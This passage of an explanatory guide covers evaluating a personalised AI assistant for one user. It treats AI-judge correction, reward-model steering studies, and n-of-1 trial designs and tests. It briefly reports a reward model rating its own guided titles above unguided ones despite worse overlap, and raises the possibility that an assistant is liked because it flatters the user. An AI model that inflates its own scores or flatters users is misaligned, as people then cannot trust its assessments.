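Surprisingly, this is no more precise than using Ana's 60 judgments alone. The standard error is 6.4 points with the AI judge and 6.3 without it. The two agreed on only 77% of pairs, and these disagreements add as much noise as the extra verdicts remove. A later version of the method solves this by giving the AI judge a weight, λ:

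$$\text{estimate} = 60\% + \lambda\,(66\% - 70\%)$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow Ana's. Here it is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 58% with a standard error of 5.5 points. Ana would have needed about 78 judgments to get the same precision without the AI judge, so its 600 verdicts saved her about 18 judgments.

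Without the correction, the AI judge's 600 verdicts would have given 66%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 70%. That narrow interval describes the AI judge's preferences rather than Ana's. The combined interval for Ana's preferences, from 47% to 69%, still includes 50%.

A better stand-in would save her more time, but her own inconsistency limits how much. Even with a stand-in that agreed with her 90% of the time, the upper end of her accuracy ceiling, her 60 judgments would be only as informative as about 140 judgments without one.

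The correction is valid only if Ana's pairs are a random sample of the same pool and the developer hasn't used them to adjust the stand-in. It also applies only to the replies she judged. If a new version of the assistant writes longer letters, and the AI judge favors long letters more than Ana does, the judge's result will be more than ten points too high. The developer then needs a new sample of her judgments to measure the error again.

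## Running a blinded trial with one person

In the tests so far, Ana, the invented user, has judged individual replies but has not completed a piece of work with an assistant that uses her personal model. A model that ranks stored replies well may still steer an assistant poorly, so the developer also needs to test the assistant the way she would use it.

### From ranking replies to writing them

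Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness for steering. They used reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model influences a language model while it writes. At each step, the system considers the likeliest next words and picks the word v with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v) + \lambda\, r_u(v)$$

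Here π(v) is the probability the language model gives to the word v, r_u(v) is the reward score for user u once v is added, and λ controls how much the reward counts.

The study compared methods of building reward models on these measures:

- Reward accuracy is ordinary pairwise accuracy on held-out choices.
- Policy accuracy is the share of those choices in which the combined score, added up over all the words of a reply, is higher for the reply the person chose. The system still doesn't write anything.
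- Text overlap is how closely the system's own writing matches what the user wrote for the same prompt.

Reward accuracy only weakly predicted policy accuracy on a dataset of preferences between summaries. Kendall's tau between the two, across the methods, was 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09 for language models of three sizes. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29. A tau of 0.31 means that the method with the higher reward accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in about 66% of pairs of methods, compared with 54% for a tau of 0.08.

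These correlations are imprecise. Each covers only eight methods, so tau has to reach about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level. The main PRISM figures also use only one test pair from each of 139 users, which gives every accuracy a standard error of about four points. A moderate link between the two measures is still possible, but a developer shouldn't count on a strong one.

To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads the abstract of a researcher's paper and writes a title. They scored the titles partly by ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with the researcher's own title. Steering a 7-billion-parameter language model with a personal reward model that had 65.6% reward accuracy gave a ROUGE-1 score of 45.97, and steering it with a general one that had 85.0% gave 45.96. Without steering, the language model scored 45.46. The two reward models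 therefore seem to have had much the same small effect on the titles, so the steering method may be partly at fault. Putting relevant examples of the researcher's earlier preferences in the prompt worked better, at 48.90, although it didn't help the smallest language model.

Reward models were also unreliable at scoring the text they had guided. One of them, GenARM, scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles shared slightly fewer words with the researchers' own titles.

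Text overlap has limits too. If Ana would have written "I cannot pay before Friday", then "I can pay before Friday" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8 on ROUGE-1, while "You will have the money at the weekend" scores zero. She may also want better letters than her own. Pref-LaMP's accuracy scores have a further problem, because the rejected title in each pair comes from a different paper on a similar topic. A model can often find the right title by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the researcher's taste.

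Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, defend scoring a text by its overlap with the user's own, arguing that measures of meaning miss the small choices of wording that make up a style. They trained a small model to pick, from many candidate texts, the one likely to overlap most with what the user wrote. It chose better than four much larger general reward models on all nine datasets. Because they had trained it on one overlap score, they checked the result with another, BLEU. However, BLEU would also penalise a good letter that used different words from the user's.

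Better reward models sometimes lead to better writing. *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) reports that its method improved both reward accuracy and personalised generation. But Ana has no dependable automatic way to check whether this has happened in her case. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict people's ratings of personalised replies, and the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Ana can find out more directly by working with both assistants.

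### Experiments on one person

Doctors have a similar problem when a drug helps some patients and not others. They can test the drug on one patient in an n-of-1 trial, where the patient switches several times between the drug and a comparison treatment, usually in random order. According to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025), Hogben and Sim presented the idea to physicians in 1953, but no one championed it effectively until Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University did thirty years later. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published trials.

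*Therapeutic efficacy and immunoregulatory effect of Qiangji Jianli Capsule* describes a typical protocol, for patients with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Each patient goes through three cycles, and each cycle has four weeks on the capsule and four on a placebo, in random order. A one-week washout between treatments lets the effects of one fade before the next begins. The trial is blinded, and the researchers draft a report on each patient before anyone reveals which treatment the patient took in each period.

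*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such trials to personalise AI systems. For example, a system could switch its memory of the user on and off between sessions or days, and analyse the results for that user alone. The paper presents no trial data.

Psychologists and educators more often use single-case designs, which have a few long phases with many measurements in each. The simplest, AB, has a baseline phase followed by an intervention phase. A reversal design returns to the baseline and then repeats the intervention (ABAB). This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, because an unrelated change would have to come and go on the same schedule as the intervention.

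Daza describes a study by Lancioni and colleagues that used the order ABACB with eight adults with severe intellectual disabilities. In the B phases, a device gave the participant ten seconds of preferred sights and sounds whenever it detected a response. In the C phase, it provided this stimulation throughout, whatever the participant did. Participants responded more often in the B phases than in the others, so it mattered that the stimulation depended on their responses.

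### The average period treatment effect

Suppose Ana would rate today's session 72 out of 100 with the personal assistant and 65 with the general one. The effect of the personal assistant today is then seven points, but nobody can observe it, because she does today's work with only one of them. Daza calls the mean of these effects over one person's periods the average period treatment effect, or APTE. In its simplest form, with m periods, it is

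$$\text{APTE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big[Y_t(\text{personal}) - Y_t(\text{general})\big]$$

where Y_t(personal) is the rating she would give in period t with the personal assistant, and Y_t(general) is the rating she would give with the general one.

An ordinary clinical trial estimates an average effect across people. An average period treatment effect (APTE) of two points is an average across Ana's sessions alone, so she may have gained in some sessions and lost in others.

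If the assistant is chosen at random, neither one tends to get the easier tasks or the better days, so the average period treatment effect (APTE) can be estimated without seeing ratings of both assistants for any session. The estimate applies to later periods only if they resemble those in the trial.

### A protocol for Ana

Both of Ana's assistants use the same language model and write 16 candidate replies to each of her messages. The personal assistant sends her the reply that her personal model scores highest, and the general assistant sends the one that the general model scores highest. The trial could run as follows:

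1. The developer writes down the question, the rating, the statistical test and the result that would count as success, then freezes both models.
2. Ana has two practice sessions with each assistant, which don't count.
3. She then does one session a day, four days a week, for five weeks. Each session is one real task, which she chooses before she starts. The 20 sessions form ten pairs on neighbouring days, seven for letters and three for advice, to match her usual mix.
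4. For each pair, a computer tosses a coin to decide which assistant comes first. A colleague keeps the list, and neither Ana nor the developer sees it.
5. The two assistants look the same, take equally long to reply and remember nothing from earlier sessions.
6. At the end of each session, Ana answers "How well did the assistant do what you needed?" on a scale from 0 to 100.
7. After the last session, she rereads both conversations in each pair and guesses which assistant was the personal one.
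8. The developer locks the ratings and guesses, opens the list and runs the planned test.

Ana could use her rubric instead of the single question if she decides this before the first session. The plan should also say how to handle ties and missed sessions, for example by leaving out the whole pair. The final report should explain any changes made during the trial. *N-of-1 trials* notes that reporting guidelines for such trials call for this, including any change in the number or order of periods.

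### The exact test

If it made no difference which assistant Ana used, she would have given the same ratings however the coins had fallen. In each pair, the coin alone would then decide whether the higher rating went to the personal assistant. Ten coins can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways, and in 11 of these the personal assistant gets the higher rating in nine or ten pairs. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction, gives

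$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{9} + \binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{22}{1{,}024} \approx 0.021$$

If eight of the ten pairs favour the personal assistant, the calculation becomes

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{8} + \binom{10}{9} + \binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{112}{1{,}024} \approx 0.11$$

A nine-to-one split across ten pairs would be fairly good evidence that the assistant made a difference, but a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about one time in nine.

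Ten pairs can reliably detect only a large effect. If the personal assistant gave Ana the better session 75% of the time in the long run, it would win nine or ten pairs only 24% of the time. With 20 pairs, it would need to win at least 15, which would happen 62% of the time. With three pairs, the number each patient has in the capsule trial, the p-value on this test could never be below 0.25.

The test ignores how much better the better session was, which a randomisation test on the differences takes into account. Suppose the personal assistant's rating minus the general one's was 12, 8, 10, 6, 14, 4, 9, 7, −2 and −1 in the ten pairs, totalling 67. If the assistant made no difference, each of these numbers could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs, four give a total of 67 or more: the actual one, and those in which the −1, the −2 or both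 become positive. The two-sided p-value is therefore 8/1,024, or about 0.008. The average difference of 6.7 points estimates Ana's APTE, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 10 if the differences are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

These ratings favour the personal assistant in eight of the ten pairs. Counting pairs gives a p-value of 0.11, while the other test gives 0.008 on the same data. Both tests are valid, so the written plan has to specify which one to use. Counting pairs is the more cautious choice if Ana uses the scale erratically, because a single extreme rating can't dominate the result.

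### Recognising the personal assistant

If Ana can tell which assistant is hers and expects it to be better, she may rate it higher for that reason alone. People do notice personalisation. In the five-day experiment in *Tailored to you*, participants rated both kinds of personalised chatbot as more personalised than the control, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations.

The developer can remove phrases that show knowledge of Ana, such as "Since you like short letters". Some clues will remain, because Ana wants letters that sound like her, and that likeness suggests which assistant wrote them. A stronger safeguard is to replace the general assistant with one that uses another user's personal model, a sham treatment similar in purpose to the C phase in Lancioni's study. This changes the question slightly, from whether Ana's model serves her better than a general assistant to whether it serves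 her better than someone else's model.

Ana's guesses at the end are a useful check on the blinding, but a high score doesn't prove that it failed. She may have guessed that the better session was the personal one. PRISM participants mostly picked their favourite reply when Kirk and colleagues asked which one felt most personalised. If Ana guesses right in about five pairs out of ten, recognition is unlikely to explain a good result.

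### Carry-over, bad weeks and novelty

A night between sessions is enough to clear the assistant's memory, but Ana will still remember the previous session. If the personal assistant prompts her to mention the deadline at the start of a request, she may start her request to the general assistant that way the next day and get better letters from it. Such carry-over, when strong, can hide a real effect, according to *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*.

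Carry-over can also exaggerate the benefit of long-term use. Suppose a session with the personal assistant scores eight points higher than a general session when it follows a general session, but only four points higher when it follows another personal session, because the contrast has worn off. In Ana's design, about three quarters of sessions follow a session with the other assistant, so the trial would show an advantage of about seven points. If she then used the personal assistant every day, the advantage would be four points.

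*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* recommends making washouts long enough and advises against adjusting for carry-over in the analysis. If Ana's habits take a few days to change, she could alternate the assistants by week and exclude the first two days of each week from the analysis. Ten pairs would then take 20 weeks.

Ana's ratings on neighbouring days will also resemble each other, perhaps because of her mood or a difficult client. De Carvalho and colleagues explain that ignoring this autocorrelation can produce a false effect or hide a real one. The exact test avoids this problem because it relies only on the coin tosses, and a bad week lowers both ratings in a pair. The problem would return if Ana rated each of eight replies per session and the developer analysed the 160 ratings as independent results, because there would still be only ten coin tosses.

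Ratings can also change as a person gets used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days in every group, including the one without personalisation. If Ana used the general assistant for a month and then the personal one for a month, a rise like this could be mistaken for a benefit of personalisation. Randomising the order within each pair gives each assistant an equal chance of coming second.

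First impressions can also be too negative. After the first session, participants with personalised chatbots were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, but the gap narrowed over the week. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, so its different instructions may explain part of the gap. Ana's practice sessions should keep some of these early reactions out of her results.

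### A sleep trial whose result disappeared

*Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Blood Glucose, Food Cravings, and Affect* (Daza, Wac and Oppezzo, 2019) is the original account of the sleep trial whose result changed with the statistical model. Two of the researchers were the participants, but one's data collection failed after a week, so all the results are from the other, Katarzyna Wac. Her 24-day trial had four pairs of three-day periods. One period in each pair began with a night of at most four hours' sleep, followed by two nights of recovery, and the other had normal sleep throughout. The order within each pair was random, but she knew how long she had slept.

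A sensor measured her blood glucose about every 15 minutes. The researchers expected short nights to raise it, but in their planned analysis it was about 9% lower the following day (p = 0.0063). Daza later described this first estimate as an increase of 0.011 on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.023), but the original report gives those figures for a gradual drift from one period to the next.

The planned analysis had treated 845 glucose readings as independent. The researchers checked this assumption and found that each reading was closely related to the two before it. When they added those two readings to the model, the effect of sleep was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.66). The revised model is more believable, but it doesn't prove that short nights had no effect. The earlier readings mostly came from the same day, so including them could remove part of a real effect from the estimate.

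An exact test on daily averages would have prevented the false alarm. With four pairs, the two-sided p-value could not have been below 2/16, or 0.125, even if glucose had been lower after every short night.

Changing the analysis also produced effects that the planned one hadn't found. The planned model showed no link between sleep and food cravings. In a simpler model, the odds of a craving were 30 times higher after a short night (p = 0.01), but that model used only 19 answers, and the 95% interval ran from 3 to 784. When the researchers used Wac's later answer wherever she had given two conflicting ones, the odds ratio fell to 10 (p = 0.07). Daza and colleagues label these findings as post hoc and treat them as hypotheses for another trial. Ana's developer can explore her ratings in the same way after reporting the planned test.

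### When there is no going back

Alternating the assistants makes sense only if Ana can return to her starting point. If the personal assistant teaches her to write better complaint letters, she'll keep that skill when she goes back to the general one. Daza notes that this is a common problem in education, since people can't easily unlearn things.

The usual replacement is a multiple baseline design, in which participants start the intervention at different times. If each person's results improve only after that person starts, a shared cause, such as a quiet month at work, is unlikely to explain the improvement.

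Ana could use the same idea on her own by staggering the change across four kinds of task, such as client letters, emails to colleagues, career advice and meeting notes. She starts with the general assistant for all four, then switches one kind to the personal assistant every two weeks, in random order. There are 24 possible orders. If her ratings fit the actual order better than any of the other 23, the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. The weakness is that a skill she learns from client letters may improve her emails before she switches those over, which would make the personal assistant look less useful than it is.

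### From one trial to a series

A good result in Ana's trial would be evidence about her, for the kinds of task she brought and the weeks she took part. It wouldn't show that her colleagues would benefit, or whether she liked the personal assistant because it was useful or because it flattered her. *Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials* notes that researchers can generalise from single-person trials only by combining several.

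Suppose 20 users follow Ana's protocol. If the choice of assistant made no difference to anyone, the expected number of users with nine or more pairs in favour of the personal assistant would be about 0.2. Five such users would be strong evidence that it helps some people, even if the average over all 20 was close to zero. The number of users with nine or more pairs in favour of the general assistant would likewise suggest whether personalisation makes things worse for anyone. Partial pooling across the 20 users could also improve each user's estimate.

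*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* recommends different analyses for testing whether two treatments are identical and for predicting the effect on future patients. A prediction has to allow for differences between people. Suppose the 20 users gained three points on average, and their true gains had a standard deviation of six points. The average would be accurate to within about three points, but a new user's gain could plausibly be anywhere from −9 to 15.
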